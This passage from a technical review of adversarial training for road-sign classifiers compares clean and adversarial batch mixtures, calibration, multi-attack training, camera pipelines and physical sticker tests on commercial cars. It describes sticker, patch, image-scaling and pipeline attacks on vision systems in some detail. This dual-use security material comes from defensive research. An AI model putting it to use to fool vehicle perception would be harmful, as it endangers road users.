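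Keeping clean images in the batch didn't further improve accuracy on corrupted images. Kireev and colleagues trained networks on batches in which 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the images were adversarial. At the best perturbation limit for each share, training only on adversarial images matched the 75% mixture and beat the 25% and 50% mixtures.

Clean images matter more when the altered images contain random noise. A network trained only on noisy images adapts to the strength of their noise and does worse on cleaner ones. On CIFAR-10, making half of each batch clean raised average accuracy on corrupted images from 80.5% to 85.0%. Rusak and colleagues used the same half-and-half split on ImageNet with ResNet-50. Accuracy on corruptions other than noise rose from 42.3% to 47.1%, though accuracy on fog fell by only about 2 points. But noise training gave little protection against adversarial attacks.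 With changes limited to a quarter of a brightness unit, the network scored 28.1%, compared with 58.5% for an adversarially trained one.

All these corruptions are synthetic, and most of the images show animals and everyday objects. Kireev and colleagues cite earlier evidence that gains on synthetic corruptions don't always carry over to real changes in conditions. The fog losses are large enough to justify testing a road-sign classifier in real fog, but they don't predict its accuracy there.

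Testing classes and weather separately can also miss weak spots, because a traffic sign that a classifier recognizes reliably in sunshine may be among its least accurate classes in frost. Benz and colleagues found that cats were the CIFAR-10 class most vulnerable to adversarial attack, but that dogs were the most vulnerable to most types of natural corruption.

### Can the car trust the classifier's confidence?

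A driving system may use the classifier's confidence as well as its answer, for example by ignoring any stop sign reported with less than 80% confidence. A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. The expected calibration error measures the mismatch by sorting predictions into groups of similar confidence:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_g - \text{confidence}_g\big|.$$

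Here $n_g$ of the $n$ predictions fall in group $g$. If a classifier reports 90% confidence for a group and gets 75% of it right, the gap for that group is 15 points. Kireev and colleagues measured this error for the networks with the best accuracy on corrupted images:

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, corrupted | ImageNet subset, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.9% | 16.6% | 10.0% |
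| Adversarial, pixel limit | 3.9% | 10.8% | 12.4% |
| Adversarial, $L_2$ limit | 3.7% | 10.5% | 9.4% |

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training made confidence slightly less reliable on clean images and much more reliable on corrupted ones. On the ImageNet subset, adversarial training with a pixel limit made confidence less reliable.

Temperature scaling, a common correction, divides the network's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities, which changes the confidence but not the chosen class. With a constant fitted on clean images, the calibration error on corrupted CIFAR-10 images fell from 16.6% to 11.3% for the ordinary network and from 10.5% to 5.8% for the $L_2$ version. On the ImageNet subset, the two networks had almost equal errors after scaling, at 6.4% and 6.5%.

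A low calibration error doesn't make a classifier useful. On a test set with the same number of images in each class, a classifier that always gave every class the same probability would have a calibration error of zero. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, calibration error on corrupted images tended to fall as the perturbation limit rose, even after accuracy had begun to drop, so some of the improvement may simply reflect lower confidence. If a car kept the 80% threshold after switching to a less confident network, it could ignore more stop signs that the classifier had identified correctly.

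## How does the assumed attack change the right mixture?

The attack a designer expects determines what the adversarial part of a batch should contain and how much it lowers clean accuracy. Most of the results so far assume changes of up to 8/255 to every pixel. In one road-sign experiment, doubling that limit lowered clean accuracy by about 2 points, while training against stickers lowered it by 3 to 6 points compared with ordinary training. Training against several kinds of attack at once often lowers clean accuracy only slightly more than training against one, but the network usually resists each kind less well than a network trained against that kind alone.

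### Larger changes

Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, trained a small network on 16 classes of American road signs from the LISA dataset. They raised the perturbation limit in stages, from 4/255 to 8/255 to 16/255, continuing each time from the network trained at the previous limit. Training that began at 16/255 made no progress. The table shows accuracy on 1,148 images, with PGD-20 as the attack.

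| Training limit | Clean accuracy | Attack at 4/255 | Attack at 8/255 | Attack at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 98.69% | 61.58% | 24.65% | 5.14% |
| 4/255 | 99.13% | 91.90% | 56.53% | 12.02% |
| 8/255 | 98.72% | 93.64% | 76.22% | 28.13% |
| 16/255 | 96.95% | 92.51% | 86.76% | 54.01% |
| 32/255 | 65.63% | 50.78% | 46.08% | 36.49% |

For training limits up to 8/255, any effect on clean accuracy is too small to distinguish from chance. Raising the limit from 8/255 to 16/255 lowers clean accuracy by 1.8 points. Against attacks of 4/255, the larger limit also lowers accuracy on attacked images. It is worthwhile against attacks of 8/255 if the attack rate is above about 14%, and against attacks of 16/255 if the rate is above about 6%. At a limit of 32/255, the network got worse on every measure, including accuracy under the largest attack.

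Training beyond the expected limit raised accuracy at 8/255 by 10.5 points on these signs, but by almost nothing on CIFAR-10. Wang and Liu tested an option in ReBAT, a 2023 method that treats training as a contest between the network and the attack and strengthens the attack partway through. The option raises the training limit to 10/255 after the first cut in the learning rate, halfway through training. They tested it on ReBAT and on RPAT++, their own method combined with ReBAT. All the tests used a limit of 8/255.

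| Method | Limit late in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReBAT | 8/255 | 82.09% | 50.72% |
| ReBAT | 10/255 | 77.57% | 50.91% |
| RPAT++ | 8/255 | 82.63% | 51.00% |
| RPAT++ | 10/255 | 79.25% | 51.25% |

With the larger limit, ReBAT lost 4.5 points of clean accuracy and gained 0.2 points of robustness, so that limit would raise overall accuracy only if attackers altered more than about 96% of images. Wang and Liu advise against using it by default. The comparison doesn't show how much the larger limit would help against an attacker who could change pixels by 10/255. The road-sign gain may look larger than it is, because PGD-20 is a weaker test than AutoAttack.

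### Drawing the limit at random

A designer who doesn't know the attacker's limit can draw the training limit at random for each image, as Kurakin and colleagues did. Their one-step attack changes nearly every pixel by the full limit, so training at a fixed 16/255 would never include a change of 4/255. PGD can stop anywhere within the limit, so a fixed limit should be less of a problem.

The limit on pixel changes for each adversarial image was drawn from the positive half of a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 brightness units, cut off at 16. About 40% of the adversarial images had a limit below 4 units, and only 9% had one above 12. The average limit was 5.8, so describing this as training at 16/255 would greatly overstate the size of the changes. After this training, accuracy under the one-step attack stayed between 73.5% and 74.5% at every test limit from 2/255 to 16/255.

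### Stickers instead of pixel-wide changes

Wu and colleagues tested whether pixel-wide training helps against stickers, which fall outside any small pixel limit. They used 40 stop signs and a simulated attack that fills a fixed set of small rectangles with the most harmful pattern it can find. They also developed a training method based on rectangles. For each image, it works as follows:

1. Slide a grey square of 7 by 7 pixels across the 32 by 32 image, two pixels at a time, and find the position that raises the loss most.
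2. Keep that position and run PGD inside the square, with a limit of half the brightness range. That is enough to turn mid-grey into any colour.
3. Train on the resulting image with its correct label.

The square covers about 5% of the image. Trying every position takes up to 256 forward passes per image, in addition to the PGD steps. A faster version uses the gradient to pick the 10 most sensitive positions and tries only those.

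The table also includes randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common prediction. Wu and colleagues used 1,000 copies per image, which is a lot of computation for a car's computer.

| Training | Clean, all 16 classes | Clean, stop signs | Stop signs with stickers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.69% | 100% | 25% |
| Pixel-wide, 16/255 | 96.95% | 97.5% | 42.5% |
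| Randomised smoothing | 98.22% | 100% | 62.5% |
| Rectangles, fast search | 95.82% | 100% | 84% |
| Rectangles, full search | 92.51% | 100% | 90.5% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that the pixel-wide network did poorly against stickers because it was trained on the wrong kind of attack. The training itself hadn't failed, since the network kept 86.76% accuracy under the pixel-wide attack at 8/255.

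Rectangle training lowered clean accuracy by 2.9 points with the fast search and 6.2 with the full one, but clean accuracy on the 40 stop signs did not fall. A designer who looked only at stop signs would see the protection but miss the additional mistakes on the other 15 classes. A square of this size can cover the digit that separates one speed limit from another, which may explain some of those mistakes.

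With only 40 signs, each one counts for 2.5 percentage points. The 90.5% also comes from the best of 16 versions with different rectangles, searches and numbers of PGD steps, all tested on the same signs. Their accuracies under the strongest sticker attack ranged from 71% to 90.5% and did not rise or fall steadily with the number of steps. The best figure therefore probably overstates the accuracy a new user would get, though even the worst version beat the two older defences.

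Wu and colleagues then tried a patch attack, designing one pattern to work on many signs and placing it at random. The training rectangles still covered 5% of the image, but the patch could be larger.

| Training | No patch | 5% patch | 10% patch | 20% patch | 25% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.38% | 75.87% | 58.62% | 33.10% | 22.47% |
| Pixel-wide, 16/255 | 96.77% | 86.93% | 70.21% | 51.13% | 40.77% |
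| Rectangles, fast search | 94.69% | 90.68% | 88.41% | 72.30% | 58.71% |

Pixel-wide training helped more here, perhaps because a single pattern for many signs is a weaker attack than one made for each image. Against the smallest patch, rectangle training gained only 3.8 points over pixel-wide training and lowered clean accuracy by 2.1 points, so it breaks even when about 36% of images are attacked. Against the 20% patch, the break-even rate falls to about 9%.

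The loss in clean accuracy also depends on the images. In a face-recognition task with 10 people, a network trained on rectangles and an ordinary network both scored 99.30% without a patch. With a 10% patch, the rectangle-trained network scored 97.83% and the ordinary one 41.21%. On the same faces, pixel-wide training lowered accuracy under a 5% patch from 80.69% to 48.26%.

*Open-set Adversarial Defense with Clean-Adversarial Mutual Learning* (2022) tests the rectangle attack on everyday objects and reports that adversarial training kept 87.48% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 60.25% on Tiny ImageNet. The study also tests whether networks can recognise images from unfamiliar classes, so its results aren't directly comparable with the road-sign figures. All these experiments alter digital images, so they don't measure the effects of printing, distance or lighting.

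### Why one network may not resist every kind of change

An $L_1$ limit caps the sum of all the changes in an image. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, a limit of 12 lets an attacker turn four black pixels white, since each pixel has three values. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.03 adds up to about 92, far above that limit. Training against either attack therefore leaves out most of the changes the other can make.

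Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that it can be impossible for a model to resist both types of attack. In the artificial problem of Tsipras and colleagues, an attacker who can change every pixel slightly can reverse all the weak features, while an attacker with an $L_1$ limit of 2 can reverse the strong feature.

If an example of class +1 has a correct strong feature, then after the pixel-wide attack its strong feature points to +1 and its weak ones to −1. An example of class −1 looks the same after the other attack has reversed its strong feature, so no classifier can tell the two apart, even though their correct answers differ. Averaged over all the data, the accuracies under these two attacks add up to exactly 100%, so no classifier can exceed 50% on both, and always giving the same answer already achieves 50% on each.

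### Dividing a batch among attack types

Photographs are less extreme, and training on several types does help. Tramèr and Boneh proposed two ways to combine them. For $n$ attack types, with $x'_i$ as the adversarial version made by type $i$, the network can minimise either the average loss or the largest one:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(f(x'_i), y) \quad \text{or} \quad \max_i L(f(x'_i), y).$$

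If three attacks on an image give losses of 0.2, 0.4 and 2.4, averaging them gives a loss of 1.0, and all three attacked versions influence the update. Worst-case training uses only the version with a loss of 2.4. Drawing one attack type at random takes less computation than either. *Adaptive Smoothness-weighted Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations with Its Stability Analysis* (2022) lists all three strategies. The algorithm in *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) randomly draws one type for each batch. The table shows what happens to 32 original images when there are three attack types.

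| Strategy | Adversarial images in the update | Weight of each type | Attacks per original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 96 | One third | 3 |
| Worst case | 32 | Varies with the network's current weaknesses | 3 |
| One type per batch, equal chances | 32 | One third over many batches | 1 |

None of these strategies has a separate clean loss, so the adversarial share is 100% in every row, and the designer chooses how to divide it.

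Tramèr and Boneh compared the average and worst-case strategies on CIFAR-10, with a pixel limit of 4/255 and an $L_1$ limit of about 7.8. The last column shows union accuracy, the share of images the model classifies correctly whichever attack the attacker picks.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Pixel-limit attack | $L_1$ attack | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
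| Pixel limit only | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| $L_1$ only | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Both, average | 91.1% | 64.1% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| Both, worst case | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

Adding the second attack type to pixel-limit training lowered clean accuracy by less than a point and raised union accuracy by more than 40 points. The main loss was in the third column, where accuracy fell by 5.3 points with the worst-case strategy. The gap between the average and worst-case strategies could be due to chance in a test on 1,000 images.

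Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, noted that both strategies run each attack separately, so no attack can build on another's changes to the image. Their method, multi steepest descent, combines the attacks by trying one move of each type from the current image at every step and keeping the move that raises the loss most. They trained a variant of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with perturbation limits of 0.03 per pixel, 0.5 for $L_2$ and 12 for $L_1$.

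| Training | Clean accuracy | Pixel-limit attack | $L_2$ attack | $L_1$ attack | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel limit only | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| $L_2$ only | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| All three, worst case | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| All three, average | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| Multi steepest descent | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

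Training on $L_2$ changes alone gives higher clean and union accuracy than pixel-limit training, so it is the fairer baseline for the combined methods. Among the networks in the table, $L_2$ training has the best average accuracy up to an attack rate of about 30%, the average strategy is best from there to 35%, and multi steepest descent is best above that. On MNIST, the worst-case strategy had higher union accuracy than the average strategy, 42.1% against 34.9%, so neither of these two is reliably better. Multi steepest descent had the highest union accuracy on both datasets.

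### Recent results and what "union" means

Recent methods have raised union accuracy only modestly. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) uses a mixture of experts, a network with several specialised parts and a component that controls their use for each image. Its union accuracy was 18.23% on CIFAR-100, against 15.21% for multi steepest descent, and 39.65% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, against 35.84%. Its clean accuracy on the ImageNet subset, 73.58%, was the highest among the methods compared.

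Papers define "union robustness" differently, so readers need to check each definition. *Generalist++* (2025) uses the term for the average of two robust accuracies. By that definition, Tramèr and Boneh's network with pixel-limit training would score about 44%, but its accuracy is only 16.4% when the attacker can choose the attack. Scores also depend on the attack limits. *S2O* (2026) reports union accuracy for two settings with the same $L_1$ limit of 12 but different pixel limits, 2/255 and 8/255, and a network can score very differently on the two.

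Standard tests still miss much of this weakness. *Auto-ART* (2026) examined ten models from RobustBench, a public collection of robust classifiers. Their accuracy was on average 23.5 points lower under the worst of several attack types than under a pixel-limit attack alone. The models trained with a pixel limit were consistently weakest against $L_1$ attacks.

Adding more attack types to the batch can also undo earlier gains. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) covers 21 attacks, including "semantic" ones, which alter properties such as colour. Training against pixel-level attacks improved robustness to most semantic attacks, but training against most semantic attacks reduced pixel-level robustness. The network had already been trained against a pixel-limit attack, so it had more pixel-level robustness to lose.

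An attacker may combine attack types instead of choosing one. Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 network on both pixel changes and small rotations or shifts, and it kept 65.7% union accuracy. When the attacker could apply both to the same image, using part of each one's limit, accuracy fell to 56.0%. A sign photographed at an angle and altered slightly would combine changes in this way, so a training batch that contains each change only separately may not be enough.

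### What the attacker knows

What the attacker knows about the network affects how useful a mixture is more than it affects what the mixture should contain. Adversarial training normally computes the attack from the network's current weights, which assumes that the attacker has full access. A black-box attacker doesn't, but can make images that fool a substitute network and try them on the real system, or query the real system and observe its outputs.

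Transferred attacks usually do less damage than attacks made with full access to the network, as they did to Mądry and colleagues' robust network. An ordinary network may also classify more of the transferred images correctly, which would reduce the benefit of robust training. Suppose that robust training lowers clean accuracy by 3 points and raises accuracy under attack by 60 points when the attacker has full access, but by only 30 when the images are transferred. The attack rate at which robust training breaks even then rises from 4.8% to 9.1%.

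One-step adversarial images transfer between models better than multi-step ones, so a designer who expected only transferred attacks could train on one-step examples. But every car sold contains a copy of the model's weights, and once someone extracted them, that protection would fail against multi-step attacks.

An attack with full access to the network can also be a weaker test than one with less access. Tramèr and Boneh trained a network on MNIST against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, then tested it against $L_2$ changes of up to 2. It kept 78.1% accuracy under PGD, which uses the network's weights, but only 14.0% under an attack that used only the predicted class.

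The cause was in the network's first layer, where some filters ignored any pixel value below 0.3. Most pixels in these images are black, with a value of 0, so the permitted changes across all pixels never passed the threshold. A larger change to a few pixels did, but PGD could not detect this from the gradient at 0. Networks trained on three attack types learned the same thresholding. With the worst-case strategy, accuracy under $L_2$ changes was 75.7% with PGD and 59.7% with the attack that used only the network's predictions.

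Training can thus reward a network for hiding the gradient instead of resisting the attack. Wang and Liu list earlier defences, including input denoising and randomisation, that mostly relied on such misleading gradients and failed once attackers adapted. A fair test needs an adaptive attack, designed by someone who knows how the defence works. The tester should try larger patches and other shapes on a network trained on 5% rectangles, and combined attacks on one trained on separate attack types. Testing both networks with attacks that use no gradients also helps to catch hidden weaknesses.

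### Measured clean cost by threat model

The accuracy losses below are relative to ordinary training on the same data unless the row names another baseline. Each applies only to the network and dataset tested.

| Threat model | Adversarial examples to train on | Measured clean cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel changes up to 8/255, road signs | PGD, with the limit raised in stages to 8/255 | None detectable |
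| Pixel changes up to 16/255, road signs | PGD, with the limit raised in stages to 16/255 | 1.7 points |
| Stickers covering about 5% of a road sign | Squares in the most harmful position, filled by PGD | 2.9 to 6.2 points |
| Pixel changes up to 4/255, CIFAR-10 | PGD at 4/255 | 3.7 points |
| Pixel changes up to 4/255 or $L_1$ changes up to 7.8, CIFAR-10 | The more harmful of the two versions of each image | 4.5 points |
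| Pixel, $L_2$ or $L_1$ changes, CIFAR-10 | Multi steepest descent | 2.2 points more than pixel-limit training |
| Pixel changes up to 8/255, with a safety margin, CIFAR-10 | ReBAT, with the limit raised to 10/255 halfway through | 4.5 points more than ReBAT at 8/255 |
| One-step changes up to 16/255, ImageNet | One-step examples with a random limit, in half of each batch | 0.8 points |

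## How do the camera and the rest of the system change what an attacker can do?

Most of the robust accuracies so far assume an attacker who can edit the exact pixel values that reach the classifier. Someone at the roadside can't do that. A sticker or a beam of light has to keep its effect through the lens, the sensor and several rounds of processing, often for seconds rather than a single frame. In a test on four commercial cars, the attack failed completely in 28 of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car. But each stage between the scene and the driving decision also gives attackers something new to exploit, and physical changes don't have to stay within a limit such as 8/255.

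### From the scene to the decision

*SoK* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024), a survey of security research on car cameras, traces an image from the physical world through the sensor and image processor to the driving software. The table follows that path. Its middle column describes general tendencies, which vary between cameras.

| Stage | Effect on a small pixel-wide pattern | Opening for an attacker |
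|---|---|---|
| Scene | Distance shrinks it, and angle and lighting distort it | Stickers, projected images and altered objects |
| Lens | Blur removes the finest detail | A translucent film on the lens, or sound that disturbs a movable lens |
| Exposure | Overexposed areas lose it, and noise hides it in the dark | Strong light that blinds the camera |
| Sensor readout | Each sensor pixel usually records only one colour | Changing light that leaves stripes, because many sensors read one line at a time |
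| Link to the processor | None | Replacing the image data on the way |
| Image processing | Noise removal and sharpening weaken or strengthen it | Patterns tuned to one processor |
| Compression, cropping and resizing | Much fine detail disappears | Patterns that emerge only after resizing |
| Tracking and decision | The system may outvote or remember one wrong frame | False detections that the system remembers |

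A formula from Zhang, Dong and Heide (2021), in *All You Need is RAW*, shows what the sensor does to a small change. Each sensor pixel collects electrons released by light, and its raw value is

$$b + n_q + \kappa \min(e_s,\; n_d + n_I + e).$$

Here $e$ is the number of electrons from the scene, $e_s$ is the most the pixel can hold, and $\kappa$ is the gain. The black level $b$ is the reading without light. The remaining terms are noise from the electronics ($n_d$), from heat ($n_I$) and from rounding to a digital value ($n_q$).

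Suppose a pixel can hold up to 10,000 electrons. Ignoring later brightness adjustments, a change of 8/255 is about 314 electrons. Light arrives at random, so a half-full pixel varies by about 71 electrons from one exposure to the next, and the change stands out. At night, the camera might raise the gain until 100 electrons count as full brightness. The same change is then about 3 electrons, which is less than the random variation of about 7 at half brightness. Adding light to a pixel that is already full has no effect.

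An adversarial pattern can still work in a noisy image because its effect adds up across thousands of pixels, while the noise largely cancels. Resizing averages out noise in the same way. Reducing an image of 1,920 by 1,200 pixels to 224 by 224 leaves one pixel for every 46. If the software averages all 46, a change to one almost disappears. But if it samples only a few, an attacker can put the whole pattern in those pixels, and the full-size image will still look normal. *Adversarial RAW* (2022) applies this kind of image-scaling attack to the camera's processing chain.

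Later stages of the system can also affect earlier ones. The driving software often sets the exposure, so a bright light can change how the camera records a sign elsewhere in the view. Kühr and colleagues show that high dynamic range imaging, which can merge exposures taken with different settings, weakens blinding attacks.

### One attack, several cameras

The camera's image processor can affect whether an adversarial pattern works. In *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines*, Phan, Mannan and Heide (2021) ran the same ResNet-101 classifier on the output of two commercial processors and two simple software ones. They photographed 1,000 ImageNet pictures on a monitor and added small changes to the raw sensor data. Commercial processors provide no gradients, so the researchers trained a neural network to imitate each one and used that network to compute the attack.

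The attack produced the chosen wrong class in 93.5% to 98.2% of cases on the processor it was designed for. When the same raw images went through a different processor, the classifier made an error in 14.5% to 94.3% of cases. For attacks designed for one of the two commercial processors and run through the other, the error rates were 28.4% and 34.3%. Phan and colleagues also designed attacks to work on one processor but not the others. These still succeeded at least 92.2% of the time on the target processor, and caused errors with any other processor in less than 5% of cases. A similar attack designed to work with only one of two lenses succeeded about 90% of the time.

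A road-sign classifier that passes a test with one camera could therefore fail with another, even if its weights haven't changed. But differences between cameras don't reliably protect a classifier from attack. *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks Against Person Detection* (Wei et al., 2024) optimised a patch against a simulated processor while a second procedure repeatedly adjusted the processor's settings to weaken the patch. The resulting patch hid people from detectors across two cameras and four smartphones.

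### Editing pixels and altering the scene

To edit pixel values after capture, an attacker needs access to the car's software or to the connection between camera and processor. *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks* (Hamon and Junklewitz, 2023) describes a scenario in which attackers reach the manufacturer's firmware servers and alter the images in a whole fleet. These attackers have little reason to stay within 8/255, since nobody in the car inspects the images that reach the classifier. They could replace the picture of the sign altogether, and adversarial training would not protect against that.

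An attacker who can alter only the scene can exceed a small pixel limit, for example with a sticker. But the pattern must be printable or projectable, and it can't adapt to each frame unless the attacker uses a screen or projector. Small pixel limits are useful in practice because they cover small changes from any cause. If a stain, a faint projection and an edited file all alter the final image by less than 8/255, the same worst-case test applies to all of them.

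### Averaging over viewpoints and lighting

A pattern that fools a classifier from one exact position may fail a metre further on. Attackers deal with this through expectation over transformation, which looks for a single pattern that works on average over many simulated views:

$$\max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[L(f(t(x + M\delta)), y)\big].$$

Here $t$ is a random transformation from a set $T$, such as a rotation, a change of brightness or a blur. The mask $M$ is 1 where the attacker can alter the object and 0 elsewhere. Suppose one pattern fools the classifier 95% of the time from straight ahead and 10% of the time from each of two other angles, while another fools it 60% of the time from each of the three angles. The averages are 38% and 60%, so the method selects the second pattern.

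Some objects are easier to simulate than others. *UV-Attack* (2025) notes that researchers have approximated changes in viewpoint for stop signs and cars by shifting, rescaling and shearing the image or by using 3D models. Clothes on a moving person fold in ways that such simple transformations don't capture.

Using the formula for training would mean making one pattern per object, applying it under many simulated views, and training on the resulting images with the correct label. The clean images in the batch should go through the same transformations. Otherwise the network might learn to treat tilt or blur as a sign of an attack, a problem similar to label leaking.

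At the same pixel limit, these training examples are weaker than ordinary PGD examples, because a pattern that must work in every view is rarely the most damaging one for any particular view. They are useful because they can represent large physical changes, such as stickers, without assuming that the attacker redesigns the sticker for every frame. Averaging over 100 transformations makes each attack step take about 100 times as much computation, though an engineer can instead draw one random transformation per step and accept a noisier gradient.

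### What a physical attack needs in practice

Hamon and Junklewitz, researchers at the European Commission, tried to reproduce GRAPHITE, a method for designing patches that fool road-sign classifiers. They assumed full access to a small network trained on German road signs. GRAPHITE averages over 100 transformations and repeatedly trims the patch to the regions that matter most.

The original program fooled the network in 77.53% of transformed views, and the researchers' own version did so in 75.37%. With a different set of transformations, the average fell to 54.97%. The researchers suspect that the attack overfits to the transformations it was designed with. A network trained on patches from one set of simulated views could have the same weakness, so it should be tested on a different set.

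In a further simulation, the attack initially had a success rate of 70%. The rate fell to 35% with a brighter image and to 23% with a change of perspective. It fell to 7% when the simulation combined a slightly rotated patch, altered ink colours, a brighter and more saturated image, and a change of perspective.

They then printed patches on office paper and stuck them to a real European stop sign in a laboratory. The attack tolerated changes in lighting fairly well, but a small change in camera angle could determine whether it worked. Despite their expertise and the controlled conditions, they never found a reliable procedure, and they concluded that such attacks on real roads would need considerable resources and knowledge. They also noted that an attacker might get a similar effect by altering a sign at random.

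The physical test was small and qualitative and covered only one attack. A better-equipped group could do more, and other researchers have 3D-printed objects that a classifier gets wrong from many angles. Still, a success rate from a simulation is weak evidence that an attack will work in the physical world until somebody has printed the pattern and photographed it under conditions the simulation didn't include.

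### Tests on commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested published attacks on the sign-recognition systems of four cars. The cars were four of these five models: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. The researchers did not say which four, to protect the manufacturers. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits, and one recognised both.

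The researchers chose three attacks, known as RP₂, SIB and FTE, that had already fooled networks they weren't designed on in physical tests. All three are hiding attacks, which use stickers to stop a system from detecting a real sign. The cars' software is secret, so the researchers designed the stickers on two public object detectors. They ran 30 tests, covering every combination of the three attacks, two detectors and five pairings of car and sign.

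The researchers placed the signs on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons and drove towards them from about 50 metres away at 5 miles per hour, three times for each test. An attack counted as successful if the car didn't display a stop sign before passing it, or a speed limit sign while passing it. When the signs had no stickers, the cars displayed all of them.

| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper | Tests that succeeded on the cars |
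|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% on average | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

Both successful attacks hid the stop sign from the same car in all three runs, so that car's stop-sign detection was more vulnerable than the public networks in the original papers. The same attacks didn't hide the speed limit sign from it. FTE failed every time, although it had the best published record and had previously worked on an unnamed commercial car. Stored maps can't explain the failures, because no map contained the temporary signs.

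Each test was run only three times, and an attack that fails all three could still have a true success rate of about 60%. The low overall success rate is more reliable because it is based on 90 runs. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but that figure counts every car sold by the five brands, and they tested at most one model from each.

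### How a car's memory changes the odds

Wang and colleagues showed each car a sign for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the spot. Three of the four cars responded as if the sign were still there. The researchers call this spatial memorisation, because the car stores the sign until it passes the location rather than for a fixed time.

When a car remembers a sign after detecting it once, an attack that hides the sign must work throughout the approach, while an appearing attack, which makes the car detect a fake sign, needs to work only once. Earlier studies averaged the success rate over all frames, which misses this difference. Suppose an attack always fails in the first half of the approach and always works in the second. The average is 50%, but a hiding attack would fail every time and an appearing attack would succeed every time.

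Their corrected measures divide an approach of length $d$ into $n$ stretches:

$$\text{hiding} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} h_i^{\,k}, \qquad \text{appearing} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1-a_i)^{k}, \qquad k = \frac{d}{nvt}.$$

Here $h_i$ is the share of frames in stretch $i$ where the attack hides the sign, and $a_i$ is the share where a fake sign appears. The car travels at speed $v$ and needs time $t$ to memorise a sign. The exponent $k$ is the number of chances to memorise the sign in each stretch.

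With five chances and a 50% success rate at each, a hiding attack succeeds 3.1% of the time and an appearing attack 96.9%. The old average is wrong by 46.9 points in both cases. The paper gives this as the size of the possible error, but the error is more than 53 points when the success rate per chance is 67%, because a hiding attack then succeeds only about 13.5% of the time.

Wang and colleagues applied the hiding measure to outdoor recordings of printed attacks on stop signs, averaging over speeds of 25 to 35 miles per hour and memorisation times of up to one second. In these tests, the attacker had full access to the network.

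| Attack | Average over frames | Corrected for memory |
|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

The average fell from 39.1% to 12.6% when the attacks had to transfer to six other networks. The correction can also reverse a comparison. With full access, SIB's hiding attack seemed about three times as successful as its appearing attack under the old measure. Under the new one, the appearing attack was more successful, at 87.6% versus 45.1%.

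The formula depends heavily on the memorisation time, and the experiments showed only that this is one second or less. For RP₂ at 30 miles per hour, the formula gives about 15% with a time of one second and 2% with half a second. It also multiplies the chances as if they were independent. But a sticker that works at one moment probably works at the next, which makes hiding easier and appearing harder than the formula suggests. The car tests fit this, since every attack worked in either all three runs or none.

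Memory can't fully explain why the attacks failed on the cars. The one car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop signs, and the car that two attacks fooled had it. The slow test speed also helped the cars with memory. If a sign is readable from 50 metres, a car has 22 seconds to read it at 5 miles per hour but less than 4 seconds at 30. By the formula, an attack with a 90% chance of working in each second would hide the sign in 9% of approaches at 5 miles per hour and 68% at 30.

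### Defences that model the camera

Zhang, Dong and Heide use a camera's processing steps to try to remove adversarial patterns from images before classification. A neural network first converts each image into an estimate of the raw sensor data. A learned image processor and a conventional one then each turn this estimate back into a picture, and the classifier receives a blend of the two, with 70% of the weight on the learned version. Training the networks took 20,000 pairs of raw and finished photographs and required no adversarial examples.

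The table gives accuracy on ImageNet with an unmodified ResNet-101. The PGD attacker ignores the defence, while the BPDA attacker uses a method designed to get around such preprocessing.

| Preprocessing | PGD, 2/255 | PGD, 4/255 | BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 45.19% | 21.74% | 0.08% |
| Random resizing and padding | 45.38% | 27.75% | 2.66% |
| Learned noise removal | 55.26% | 50.05% | 0.03% |
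| Conversion through raw data | 68.34% | 66.17% | 38.85% |

Compression and resizing remove part of an adversarial pattern, but give almost no protection once the attacker plans for them. The raw-data method holds up much better, though an informed attacker still cuts its accuracy by more than 27 points compared with PGD at 4/255. The BPDA test required a slight change to the method, and stronger adaptive attacks may exist. The main comparison covers only attacked images, so it doesn't show how much accuracy the conversion loses on clean images.

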